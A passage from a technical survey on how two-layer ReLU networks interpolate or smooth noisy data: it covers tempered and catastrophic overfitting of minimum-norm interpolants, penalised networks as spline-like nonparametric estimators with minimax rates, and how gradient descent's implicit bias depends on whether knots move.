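This is the factor of $2/3$ in the bound of Belkin and colleagues. More data bring the two neighbours closer together, which reduces the error from the target's curvature, but each prediction still averages only two responses, so the excess error stays at about $2\sigma^2/3$.

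Meanwhile, the norm needed to fit the data grows rapidly. For $n$ equally spaced inputs on $[0,1]$, the noise contributes

$$n\,(\varepsilon_{i+1}-2\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_{i-1})$$

to the slope change at $x_i$. The bracket has variance $6\sigma^2$, so for Gaussian noise its average size is $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.95\,\sigma$. Adding up about $n$ slope changes gives a minimum norm of about $1.95\,\sigma n^2$. One period of a sine wave with height 1 has a slope variation of only $8\pi\approx25$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise alone requires a norm of about 2,000 at 100 data points and about 195,000 at 1,000. Nearly all of the norm then goes to reproducing noise.

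None of the other minimum-norm interpolants overfits benignly either. When equally spaced data are dense, the noise determines the sign of almost every slope change. Neighbouring slope changes share two of their three noise terms, with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of $-2/3$. For Gaussian noise, they have opposite signs with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\tfrac23\approx0.73 .$$

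Between such points, every minimum-norm interpolant is a straight line. So on about 73 per cent of the gaps, all of these interpolants coincide with the connect-the-dots interpolant and have the same errors. They can differ only on the other 27 per cent. When the inputs are random, these shares change, but whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic depends on the gaps where the interpolants can differ.

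### A spike between two close pairs

The six points $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.01,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1.01,1)$ and $(2,1)$ could be observations of the constant $\tfrac12$ with errors of $\pm\tfrac12$. Two pairs of inputs are 0.01 apart with outputs that differ by 1, so the line segments joining consecutive points have slopes $0$, $-100$, $0$, $100$ and $0$. The slope changes are $-100$, $+100$, $+100$ and $-100$.

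The connect-the-dots interpolant is zero between $x=0.01$ and $x=1$. The slope increases at both ends of this gap, so other minimum-norm interpolants can dip below zero there. With penalised biases, the unique minimiser replaces the two bends with a single one at $x=0.505$. It continues the steep line on the left down to $-100\cdot0.495=-49.5$, then rises along the steep line on the right. This minimiser and the connect-the-dots interpolant both have a slope variation of 400.

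The dip gets deeper as the two points in each pair get closer together. In the table below, $g$ is the distance between those points, and the integrals are over the gap between the pairs, where the connect-the-dots interpolant is always zero.

| $g$ | Lowest value | $\int\lvert f\rvert$ | $\int f^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.5 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | −49.5 | 24.5 | 809 |
| 0.001 | −499.5 | 249.5 | 83,084 |

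When $g$ shrinks by a factor of ten, the absolute error grows about tenfold and the squared error about a hundredfold. Whether such spikes make the average error large therefore depends on how we measure error and on how often close pairs occur.

Joshi and colleagues answer this for the minimiser with penalised biases, with inputs drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. They measure the $L_p$ error, the average of $|f-f_*|^p$, which is the absolute error when $p=1$ and the squared error when $p=2$.

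For $1\le p<2$, overfitting is tempered. For any Lipschitz target, the $L_p$ error is at most

$$\frac{C}{2-p}\;\mathbb E|\varepsilon|^p$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows. When the target is zero and the noise is Gaussian, Joshi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. For $p\ge2$, overfitting is catastrophic. With the same zero target and Gaussian noise, the $L_p$ error exceeds any fixed number with a probability that approaches 1.

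The proof of the tempered result gives $C=1567$, so for absolute error it shows that the average error stays finite as $n$ grows, but not that it is small.

### Why the threshold is at two

Consider a gap of length $\ell$ with neighbouring gaps of lengths $a$ and $b$. The lines across the neighbouring gaps have slopes of order $\sigma/a$ and $\sigma/b$, and the less steep of the two limits the spike. Its height is therefore of order

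$$\frac{\sigma\,\ell}{\max(a,b)} .$$

One close pair is not enough to produce a tall spike. If the right-hand pair in the example were one unit apart, the dip would be only 0.98 deep.

For random inputs, we can measure the gaps in units of the average gap. They then behave like independent exponential variables, and each is shorter than a small number $t$ with probability about $t$. Both neighbours are shorter than $t$ with probability about $t^2$, so the longer of the two, $r=\max(a,b)$, has a density of about $2r$ near zero. A spike's contribution to the $L_p$ error is proportional to $r^{-p}$. The average contribution from small $r$ is thus proportional to

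$$\int_0^1 r^{-p}\cdot 2r\,dr = \frac{2}{2-p}\qquad\text{for } p<2,$$

and infinite for $p\ge2$.

The proof by Joshi and colleagues uses the same expectation. They show that, for two independent exponential variables $a$ and $b$, the average of $1/\max(a,b)^p$ is at most $2^p/(2-p)$, which gives the factor in their upper bound. Their lower bound uses $a+b$ instead of the maximum, which changes only the constants. At $p=2$, the average of $1/(a+b)^p$ is $\int_0^\infty e^{-z}/z\,dz$, which diverges at zero.

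This divergence is slow. Among $n$ gaps, the smallest value of $r$ is typically about $n^{-1/2}$, because $r$ is below this value with probability about $1/n$. Cutting off the integral there gives a squared error that grows in proportion to $\log n$. For Gaussian noise, this gives an excess error of roughly $(2/\pi)\,\sigma^2\log n$, plus a term that does not grow. Collecting ten times as much data adds only about $1.5\,\sigma^2$ in a typical sample, although an unlucky sample can be much worse. For $p>2$, the tallest spike dominates, and the same calculation gives growth like $n^{p/2-1}$.

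Joshi and colleagues' theorem does not give a rate at which the error grows. To prove that the error has no upper bound, they consider separate groups of six neighbouring points and count only those with a particular pattern. With standard Gaussian noise, the pattern requires noise below $-1$ at the second and fifth points, noise between 1 and 2 at the other four, and a middle gap at least as long as the gaps on either side. About three groups in a million satisfy this. That is enough to prove a result in the limit of large samples, but the proof gives little information about samples of ordinary size.

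### Rare training sets and evenly spaced inputs

Even for $p<2$, the $L_p$ error has an infinite average over training sets because of extrapolation. To the left of the first data point, the interpolant continues the line through the first two points, and only the gap between them limits its slope. This single gap is shorter than $t$ with probability about $t$, so the density in the calculation above is 1 instead of $2r$, and $\int_0^1 r^{-p}\,dr$ is infinite for every $p\ge1$.

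In a typical training set, the stretch beyond the outermost data points has a length of order $1/n$ and contributes almost nothing to the error. But rare training sets that begin or end with a very close pair of points make the average error over training sets infinite. The connect-the-dots interpolant has the same problem if its end lines continue outwards, but not if it stays constant beyond the data. Mallinar and colleagues defined their three kinds of overfitting through this average. Joshi and colleagues point out that, by this definition, the minimum-norm interpolant would overfit catastrophically even in absolute error.

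A grid, with $x_i=i/n$, has no close pairs of inputs. Joshi and colleagues show that the error at any point between the data is then at most a fixed combination of the four nearest noise terms, plus a term of order $1/n$. Overfitting is therefore tempered for every $p\ge1$, both for typical training sets and on average. An experimenter who can choose the inputs can thus avoid the tall spikes by spacing the inputs evenly. The result is also a reason for caution about some analyses of interpolation, which study grids as a stand-in for random inputs.

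### Which minimum-norm interpolants have spikes

Joshi and colleagues note that their upper bounds also hold for every minimum-norm interpolant with unpenalised biases. Their lower bounds hold for at least one of these interpolants, since the minimiser with penalised biases is still a minimiser when the biases are unpenalised. But the connect-the-dots interpolant has the same minimum norm, and its excess squared error stays near $2\sigma^2/3$. So with random inputs and unpenalised biases, having minimum norm does not determine whether an interpolant's squared error stays bounded.

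The tie-breaking rules from the previous section have opposite effects. Penalties with a power below one, like the penalty on the biases, produce spikes by merging the two bends on either side of the gap. Fitting several outputs with shared hidden units removes the spikes, because the minimiser then connects the dots in every output for almost all data. Adding a second, unrelated output can therefore turn catastrophic overfitting of the first into tempered overfitting.

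Exact fitting causes the spikes. Joshi and colleagues add that, under mild assumptions, a network that balances training error against the norm converges to the target.

### Classification

Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so the height of a spike is irrelevant. Joshi and colleagues contrast their result with independent work by Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), who found tempered overfitting for two-layer ReLU classifiers with one input.

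The minimum-norm classifiers that Drabik and colleagues described are linear between the two inputs at each label switch, so they cross zero halfway between those inputs. They never cross zero within a stretch of equal labels. Therefore, if the labels switch at least three times, every minimum-norm classifier predicts the label of the nearest data point.

If the correct label is $+1$ everywhere but each training label is flipped with probability $q<\tfrac12$, the classifier is wrong on the part of the line closest to flipped points, which is about a fraction $q$ of the line. If the test labels are noisy too, its error rate is $2q(1-q)$, while the best possible rate is $q$. At $q=0.1$, the two rates are 18 and 10 per cent, regardless of the amount of training data.

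### Other norms and narrower spikes

Similar limits hold for some norms that have nothing to do with neural networks. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure a function of $d$ inputs by the size of its derivatives up to order $k$, where size means the integral of the $p$-th power. They consider every interpolant whose norm is at most $\gamma$ times the minimum. For orders $k$ between $d/p$ and $1.5\,d/p$, the excess error of all such interpolants is, with high probability, at least

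$$C\,\gamma^{-pd/(kp-d)},$$

where $C>0$ does not depend on the sample size. This rules out benign overfitting but does not distinguish tempered from catastrophic. The theorem assumes noise at every input, outputs that are rarely extreme, an input density bounded above and below, and a best possible predictor with finite norm.

The proof first builds an interpolant out of separate bumps around the data points, which gives an upper bound on the minimum norm. It then shows that many data points are both noisy and well separated from the others. Near such a point, a function within that bound can't return to the true function quickly, so the error covers a region whose size is a fixed fraction of the spacing between data points.

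Slope variation would correspond to $d=1$, $p=1$ and $k=2$, which is outside the theorem's range of $1<k<1.5$. The argument about the gaps on which all minimisers are straight replaces the theorem for one-input ReLU networks.

Benign overfitting is possible in other settings. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Kornowski and colleagues showed that two-layer networks trained on $n$ examples with randomly flipped labels overfit benignly when the input dimension is at least of order $n^2\log n$. For 100 examples, that is around 46,000 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

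When the input dimension is fixed, an interpolant can also overfit benignly if it confines its corrections for noise to tiny neighbourhoods of the data points. A minimum-norm network instead spreads each correction over the whole gap between neighbouring data points, because narrow bumps have a large norm.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, instead obtain narrow corrections from the starting weights. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in a fixed number of dimensions $d\ge2$, and the responses lie between $-1$ and $1$. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, trains only the hidden weights and biases. A small share of the hidden units start with Gaussian weights. Each of the others starts out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and the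 caps shrink as the sample grows.

Park and colleagues prove that, if the network is wide enough, the training error and the excess error both become arbitrarily small late in training. The network also converges to an exact interpolant with small excess error. In an infinitely wide network, the units with Gaussian weights approach a kernel version of penalised regression, which averages out the noise, while the localised units fit what is left over. The root mean square of the localised part is at most $\sqrt{n\,a^{d-1}}$, where $a$ is twice the radius of the caps, so this part becomes negligible if the caps are small enough.

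The caps in the theorem are extremely small. For 1,000 points on a circle and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula gives $a\approx1.7\times10^{-8}$, while the average spacing between the points is about 0.006. The training time in the guarantee grows roughly like $n^3$. The construction shows that a ReLU network of this form can fit noise harmlessly in a fixed dimension, but it relies on an unusual initialisation rather than a small norm.

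## From 2021: penalised networks as nonparametric estimators

Noisy data call for a fit that misses the observations slightly, and a positive weight penalty produces one. Take a one-input network with a skip connection and train it to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f(x_i))^2+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\sum_k\left(v_k^2+w_k^2\right).$$

If the network has at least $n-2$ hidden units and training reaches the global minimum, the function it computes also minimises

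$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f(x_i))^2+\lambda\int|f''(x)|\,dx$$

over all functions, including those that no finite network can represent. Apart from the scaling of $\lambda$, this is the problem that defines the linear version of Mammen and van de Geer's locally adaptive regression splines.

This follows from the 2019 result, because the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function equals the function's slope variation, and $n-2$ units are enough to compute one of the best functions.

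All minimisers have the same fitted values at the data points, though they can differ between them. If two minimisers had different fitted values, their average would have a lower objective, because the squared error is strictly convex in the fitted values and the penalty is convex. So every globally optimal network makes the same predictions at the inputs as the 1997 estimator. With a suitable $\lambda$, its mean squared error at the inputs therefore also shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$ if the target's slope has bounded variation.

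### Choosing the penalty

The 1997 theorem has $\lambda$ growing like $n^{1/5}$ when the squared errors are summed. Here they are averaged, so $\lambda$ has to shrink like $n^{-4/5}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations means reducing it about 40-fold. For a target with slope variation $V$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the right size is roughly

$$\lambda\approx V^{-3/5}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{4/5},$$

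up to a constant. Noisier data need a larger penalty, and a target that bends more needs a smaller one.

A fixed $\lambda$ leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose the target is $|x|$ and the inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. As $n$ grows, the noise averages out and the optimal network approaches

$$6\lambda+(1-12\lambda)\,|x|,\qquad \lambda\le\tfrac1{12}.$$

At $\lambda=0.01$ its slopes are $\pm0.88$ instead of $\pm1$, and for $\lambda\ge 1/12$ it is the constant $\tfrac12$. If $\lambda$ shrinks too fast, the network nearly interpolates the noise. An analyst rarely knows $V$ or $\sigma^2$ and usually picks $\lambda$ by comparing errors on held-out data. The theorems below assume that the right $\lambda$ is given.

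### Width and the number of parameters

Beyond $n-2$ units, extra width has no effect on the optimal fitted values. With 1,000 observations, a network of 998 units has 2,996 parameters (three per unit and two for the skip connection), and a network of 100,000 units has 300,002. At the same $\lambda$, both have the same fitted values at their global minimum.

The number of knots that remain after penalisation is a better guide to complexity. If a small change in the responses leaves the knots and the signs of their slope changes unchanged, the fitted values are the least-squares fit with those knots, shifted by an amount that depends on $\lambda$ but not on the responses. A spline with $k$ knots at data points therefore uses $k+2$ degrees of freedom, one for each knot and two for the straight line.

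Mammen and van de Geer conjectured that neighbouring knots are about $n^{-1/5}$ apart where the target curves. If so, the number of knots grows like $n^{1/5}$, which is about 4 at 1,000 observations and 16 at a million, up to a constant factor. Estimating that many coefficients contributes an error of order $n^{1/5}/n=n^{-4/5}$, which agrees with the rate.

A network can reach this rate with far fewer than $n-2$ units. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, prove the rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for any width of at least order $n^{1/5}$, and their guarantee does not change as the width grows further. Their penalty includes the biases, and they truncate predictions at a fixed bound.

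### Several inputs

For several inputs there was no classical estimator to inherit a rate from. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, derived one for targets with a bounded representation cost. The inputs lie in the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, and the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $f_0$ has a cost of at most $V$, where the cost of a function on the ball is the smallest Radon-domain cost $R_{\text{skip}}$ of any extension to the whole space. The estimator $\hat f$ is any function that minimises the squared error among all functions with a cost of at most $V$. Then, up to logarithmic factors,

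$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)^2\right]\;\le\; c_d\,V^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{\frac{d+3}{2d+3}},$$

where $c_d$ depends only on $d$. For $d=1$, the exponent of $n$ is $-4/5$.

A two-layer network with a skip connection and at least $n-(d+1)$ units can compute such an estimator. Training it with weight decay gives the same solutions as the constraint if $\lambda$ matches $V$, but the matching value depends on the data. Parhi and Nowak also prove that no estimator can have a faster rate over this class, apart from logarithmic factors. They extend the upper bound to the average error over the whole ball when the inputs are uniformly random and $n$ is large enough.

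The exponent comes from balancing approximation error against estimation error. A network with $K$ units can approximate any function in the class to within order $K^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ everywhere on the ball, which gives a squared error of order $K^{-(d+3)/d}$. Estimating the coefficients of $K$ units from noisy data adds an error of order $K/n$. The two errors are of the same order, $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, when $K$ is of order $n^{d/(2d+3)}$.

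Nobody has to choose this $K$, because the bound on the cost already limits the class. The proof counts functions instead of units. It asks how many functions we need so that every member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. As *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023) reports, the logarithm of this number grows like

$$\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}.$$

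The network's width does not appear in this expression. Adding units without raising the bound on the cost creates many new weight settings but hardly any functions that we could distinguish from the old ones using the data.

### A crease in an unknown direction

Linear estimators, which include kernel methods with a fixed kernel, do much worse on the same class. Parhi and Nowak prove that their worst-case error shrinks no faster than

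$$n^{-3/(d+3)} .$$

The one-corner calculation for kernel estimators gives the same exponent once we allow more inputs. Let the target be flat on one side of a crease and rise on the other, and average the responses within a distance $h$ of each point. Each average now uses a number of responses proportional to $nh^d$. Rounding off the crease still costs $h^2$ on a fraction $h$ of the ball, so the total error is of order

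$$h^3+\frac1{nh^d}.$$

This is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-1/(d+3)}$. A long, thin window along the crease would be far better, but a linear estimator has to fix its windows before it uses the responses, so it can't align them with a crease that could run in any direction. A network represents this target with a single unit and only has to estimate that unit's direction, position and slope.

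Parhi and Nowak illustrate this on functions of two inputs, comparing a network with a thin-plate spline, the usual extension of the smoothing spline to surfaces. Both recovered a sum of three smooth Gaussian bumps well. On a triangular wave running in one random direction, the network did well but the thin-plate spline did not. They adjusted $\lambda$ by hand for each method and compared the results by eye, so the experiment does not measure the gap between the two methods.

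They also take the gap as further evidence against explaining neural networks by kernel approximations such as the neural tangent kernel. But the theorem doesn't show how common targets with creases in unknown directions are in practice.

### How much the class does

A method suffers from the curse of dimensionality when the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On the class with bounded representation cost, the best rate approaches $n^{-1/2}$ as $d$ grows, so the curse does not appear in the exponent. The table shows how many times more observations it takes to reduce the worst-case error tenfold, ignoring constants and logarithms.

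| Inputs $d$ | Bounded cost, networks | Bounded cost, linear estimators | Bounded second derivatives, any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | at least 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 25 | at least 46 | 32 |
| 10 | 59 | at least 22,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 94 | at least $2\times10^{34}$ | $10^{26}$ |

The last column is for functions with bounded derivatives up to order two, a class that statisticians defined without networks in mind. Li, Liu and Shi prove that the best possible rate on this class is $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, and that networks with a suitable penalty reach it up to a logarithmic factor. So, up to that factor, these networks do as well as any method on this class, but they still suffer the full curse of dimensionality.

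The difference comes from what the two classes contain. A bound on the representation cost requires more smoothness as the number of inputs $d$ grows, at least for functions that vary in every direction. The class contains functions with $d+1$ square-integrable derivatives, for example, and the best rate for targets this smooth is $n^{-(2d+2)/(3d+2)}$, which approaches $n^{-2/3}$ as $d$ grows. Requiring more derivatives in higher dimensions is therefore enough to remove the curse of dimensionality from the exponent, whether or not the estimator is a network.

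The network class is larger, because it also admits rough functions that vary in only a few directions, such as a zigzag in $w\cdot x$. In 2000 the statistician David Donoho called this combination "mixed variation". Admitting the rough functions slows the limiting rate only modestly, from $n^{-2/3}$ to $n^{-1/2}$. The class leaves out functions that vary strongly in many directions at once, and Parhi and Nowak say in their 2023 review that no method can overcome the curse of dimensionality for those.

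Even within the class, the bound can be large in high dimensions despite its good exponent. The constant $c_d$ may grow quickly with $d$, and for large $d$ the bound is nearly proportional to $V$, which can itself be large for a target with many inputs. Li, Liu and Shi describe a 2024 result by Liu and colleagues that has the slower rate $n^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$ but a milder dependence on dimension. At ten inputs, its exponent is 0.545, compared with 0.565 for the faster rate, so a method with the better constant could easily do better at realistic sample sizes.

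### From noisy data to exact data

A good estimator should do better when the noise is weaker, and with exact data it should match the best possible interpolation. Classical minimax rates don't show whether an estimator does this, because they fix the noise level and absorb it into the constants. Parhi and Nowak's bound for the whole ball has a related weakness, a second term of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ that stays the same as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

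DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, worked out rates that track the noise level. Their theorem covers Besov classes on the unit cube. For one input, functions with bounded slope variation lie between two such classes with the same rate. The smallest possible worst-case error, measured as the root of the integrated squared error, is then of order

$$n^{-3/2}+\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{2/5},$$

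as long as the second term is below 1. The first term is the error that remains with exact data, because $n$ points don't determine a function between them. The terms are equal at $\sigma=n^{-11/8}$. For 100 observations of a function of ordinary size, this is about 0.002, so noise in the third decimal place can already be the main source of error.

DeVore and colleagues analyse a method that fits polynomials on small pieces and discards small coefficients; it does not use networks. But for one input and equally spaced data, we can check that a network achieves the same rate. Let $\hat f$ be a least-squares fit with slope variation of at most $V$, and let $u=\hat f-f_0$. We can split $u$ into the linear spline that joins its values at the inputs and a remainder that is zero at every input. The size of the spline is at most about the root mean squared error at the inputs, which is of order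 $(\sigma^2/n)^{2/5}$ up to logarithms. The slope variation of $u$ is at most $2V$, so by the argument for exact data the remainder contributes at most $\tfrac12V\ell^{3/2}$, where $\ell$ is the spacing. Together these bounds give the rate above.

The argument holds for every minimiser of the constrained problem. Ties between minimisers matter a great deal when a network interpolates noise, but they do not affect the rate here because the bound on the slope variation rules out tall spikes between data points.

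### Other activations and other noise

Gaussian noise is convenient for proofs, but real errors may be bounded or skewed. Li, Liu and Shi allow any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large errors are at most about as likely as under some Gaussian distribution. They also replace the ReLU by its powers $\max(0,z)^s$. Their penalty on a unit is proportional to

$$|v|\left(\|w\|_1+|b|\right)^s,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute input weights. For targets that can be represented with a bounded total penalty, the optimal rate is

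$$n^{-\frac{d+2s+1}{2d+2s+1}},$$

and penalised networks reach it up to a factor of $\log n$. With $s=1$ this is Parhi and Nowak's rate. With one input and $s=3$ it is $n^{-8/9}$, the rate for locally adaptive cubic splines. A higher power gives a faster rate because the class is smaller: its functions have no corners.

For $s>1$ this penalty is not equivalent to ordinary weight decay, so the theorem is about a training objective that few people use. The suitable $\lambda$ also depends on the target. With ten inputs and ReLU units, up to logarithmic factors, it shrinks like $n^{-0.57}$ if the target is smooth enough to belong to the network class, and like $n^{-0.61}$ if the target only has bounded second derivatives.

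### Deeper networks

A two-layer network can adapt to only one kind of spline, set by its activation function. Zhang and Wang asked whether depth removes this restriction. They studied $L$-layer ReLU subnetworks arranged in parallel and trained to a global minimum with ordinary weight decay. Each subnetwork can learn to approximate a smooth spline bump of any order, and the penalty keeps only a few of them active. The same architecture can therefore fit linear, quadratic or cubic pieces, and even different kinds in different regions. Only $\lambda$ needs tuning, and the number of subnetworks doesn't matter once it is large enough.

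The guarantee is weaker than this description suggests. For one input and targets whose second derivative has bounded variation, the mean squared error is at most of order

$$n^{-\frac{6(1-2/L)}{7-2/L}}$$

up to logarithms, plus a term that does not shrink with $n$. As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches the optimal $6/7$. But it exceeds $5/6$, the best possible for linear estimators, only when there are more than 62 layers. The extra term shrinks exponentially with depth, so it becomes negligible if $L$ grows at least like $\log n$. At any fixed depth, the theorem does not show that the error goes to zero. Its smoothness condition also narrowly excludes targets that only have bounded slope variation.

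In experiments, the parallel networks did better than the theory guarantees. Zhang and Wang used two targets, a wave with changing frequency and a function that is partly piecewise linear and partly piecewise cubic, and repeated each experiment ten times. The parallel networks adapted to both targets much as trend filtering and wavelets did, though their error at the best setting was slightly larger than that of trend filtering. An ordinary fully connected network with weight decay behaved more like a smoothing spline and did not seem to adapt to local changes in smoothness. The theory does not cover this architecture, and two targets are too few to establish that it can't adapt, but the result is a reason to be cautious about applying the two-layer theory to the networks people actually use.

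### How literally to take the equivalence

The claim that neural networks are nonparametric estimators with a smoothness penalty is literally true for two-layer ReLU networks with one input and a free skip connection. It explains why a network with far more parameters than observations need not overfit. With several inputs, the penalty defines a new estimator that is nearly optimal for its own function class and provably better on that class than any kernel method.

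With one input, this also means the network offers nothing new as an estimator. Software can solve the convex spline problem directly, whereas training the network requires solving a non-convex problem in the weights to reach the same solution.

The theorems assume that training succeeds at this, but it can fail at any width. For example, set $v=w=0$ in every hidden unit, give every unit a negative bias, and let the skip connection be the least-squares line. After any small change to the hidden weights and biases, every unit is still inactive at every data point, so the training error doesn't fall and the penalty can only rise. This is a local minimum for every $\lambda>0$, and its fit is a straight line however nonlinear the data are.

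## 2019 to 2026: whether gradient descent finds the minimum-norm function

Gradient descent starts from random weights and follows the slope of the training error downhill, so it may not reach the global minima that the theorems describe. For networks with one input, the function it finds depends largely on whether the knots move during training.

### Fixed knots and moving knots

Consider a unit $v\max(0,wx+b)$ with $w>0$ and a knot at $t=-b/w$, and let $r_i=y_i-f(x_i)$ be the residuals. Under gradient flow on $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$, the knot and the slope change $vw$ move at the speeds

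$$\dot t=-\frac vw\sum_{x_i>t} r_i\,(1+t\,x_i),\qquad \frac{d(vw)}{d\tau}=w^2\sum_{x_i>t} r_i\,(x_i-t)+v^2\sum_{x_i>t} r_i\,x_i ,$$

where $\tau$ is training time. If $v$ is much smaller than $w$, the knot hardly moves, while the slope change adapts quickly. For a knot at zero, replacing $w=v=1$ by $w=10$ and $v=0.1$ leaves the function unchanged, but the knot starts out 100 times more slowly and the slope change about 50 times faster.

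Williams, Trager and colleagues distinguish two regimes in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. In the kernel regime, the hidden weights start much larger than the output weights and the knots barely move. The knots do move in the adaptive regime, where the output weights start larger. Gradient flow keeps $v^2-w^2-b^2$ constant for every unit, so the initial imbalance persists throughout training.

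If we divide the sum of the units by their number $m$, the knots keep moving however wide the network is. If we divide by something that grows more slowly, such as $\sqrt m$, each unit changes less as $m$ grows, and the network approaches the kernel regime.

### Cubic splines from fixed knots

With fixed knots, the network's output is a linear function of the output weights. Gradient descent from $v=0$ then finds the interpolant with the smallest $\sum_k v_k^2$. Suppose all hidden weights are $\pm1$ and the $m$ knots have density $p(t)$. To produce a curvature of $f''(t)$, each knot near $t$ has to change the slope by about $f''(t)/(m\,p(t))$, so

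$$\sum_k v_k^2\approx\frac1m\int\frac{f''(t)^2}{p(t)}\,dt .$$

If the knots are spread evenly, this is the squared penalty that leads to the natural cubic spline.

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove a version for networks that train all their weights with a small step size. After we subtract a suitable straight line from the data, the trained function is, with high probability, within order $m^{-1/2}$ of the interpolant that minimises

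$$\int\frac{\big(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\big)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

Here $f_0$ is the function before training, and $\zeta(x)$ is the initial density of knots at $x$ times the average $w^2$ of the units that bend there. If the hidden weights and biases start with standard Gaussian values, $1/\zeta$ is proportional to $(1+x^2)^2$, so the penalty for curvature is 25 times as large at $x=2$ as at zero. If both start uniform on $[-1,1]$, $\zeta$ is constant on $[-1,1]$ but falls as $1/x^4$ beyond it. The change from $f_0$ is then an ordinary natural cubic spline only if we scale the inputs to that range.

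The natural cubic spline through the five points in the introduction has a slope variation of 5.31, while the minimum is 4. Its value is 0.31 at $x=1.5$ and 3.22 at $x=3.5$, where the connect-the-dots interpolant gives 0.5 and 3. So a network in the kernel regime can fit these data exactly and still compute a function whose representation cost is about a third above the minimum.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to adding a penalty. Jin and Montúfar show that after $T$ steps the network approximates a smoothing spline whose $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/T$. If the initial function is zero and we fix $T$ in advance, the resulting estimator is linear, so the limit of $n^{-3/4}$ for linear estimators on functions with bounded slope variation applies however well we choose $T$.

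### Linear splines from moving knots

When a moving knot passes a data point, the sum in its velocity gains or loses a term, and the velocity can change sign. Suppose a unit has $w=v=1$ and a knot near $x=1$, and the residual is $-1$ at $x=1$ and $0.5$ at $x=2$, with no data further right. Just to the left of 1, the knot's velocity is $-(-1\cdot2+0.5\cdot3)=0.5$. Just to the right, it is $-(0.5\cdot3)=-1.5$. The knot is pushed towards $x=1$ from both sides and stays there. The function is too high at 1 and too low at 2, and an upward bend at 1 helps correct both errors.

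By the general condition that Williams and colleagues give, knots gather at data points where the residual is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring residuals. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, an independent analysis from about the same time, adds that a data point can also repel knots or let them pass, and that its role can change as the residuals change. A cluster of knots may then split in two or move on together.

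If every knot within the range of the data ended up at a data point, the trained function would be the connect-the-dots interpolant over that range. But knot velocities are proportional to the residuals, so the knots stop wherever they are once the network fits the data. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* shows how much the result depends on initialisation by multiplying the initial hidden weights and biases by $\alpha$ and comparing the trained function with two splines. The table gives the root mean squared difference from each spline on random data, averaged over five runs that started from a flat function with evenly distributed parameters.

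| $\alpha$ | Difference from linear spline | Difference from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.442 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.050 |

The fit was close to the linear spline only around $\alpha=3$. With He initialisation, a common choice of random starting weights that concentrates the knots near zero, no value of $\alpha$ brought the average difference from the spline below 0.163. Training also did not easily move knots far from their initial positions. On a sine wave, spreading the initial knots evenly over the data reduced the average test error from 4.1 to 2.3.

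### Classification, where the weights keep growing

A regression network's weights stop changing once its residuals are zero, but a classifier's weights keep growing under the logistic loss. Since $v^2-w^2-b^2$ stays constant for each unit, the initial imbalance between the output weight $v$ and the input parameters $w$ and $b$ shrinks relative to their size as the unit grows.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that gradient flow can lead to a minimum-norm classifier. They study an infinitely wide two-layer network whose initial units point in every direction. If the normalised distribution of units and the relative influence of the training examples both converge, the limiting classifier has the largest possible margin for its norm. Equivalently, it has the smallest possible norm when rescaled to a margin of 1, where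 the norm includes the biases.

The theorem assumes this convergence and does not establish how long training takes. It also requires a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU. A separate theorem for the ReLU needs stronger assumptions and replaces the finite dataset with a continuous distribution of inputs.

Their experiments did use ReLU networks, with 1,000 units. On data with two inputs and very large initial weights, the classifier first approached the one a kernel method would choose, then moved on to the minimum-norm classifier, so the kernel regime was only a stage of training. On data with more inputs, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer.

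### Noise in the labels

Noise can keep a regression network moving after it has fitted the data. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, add fresh random noise to the label at every training step. They prove that weights with zero training error attract the network exactly when they locally minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$$

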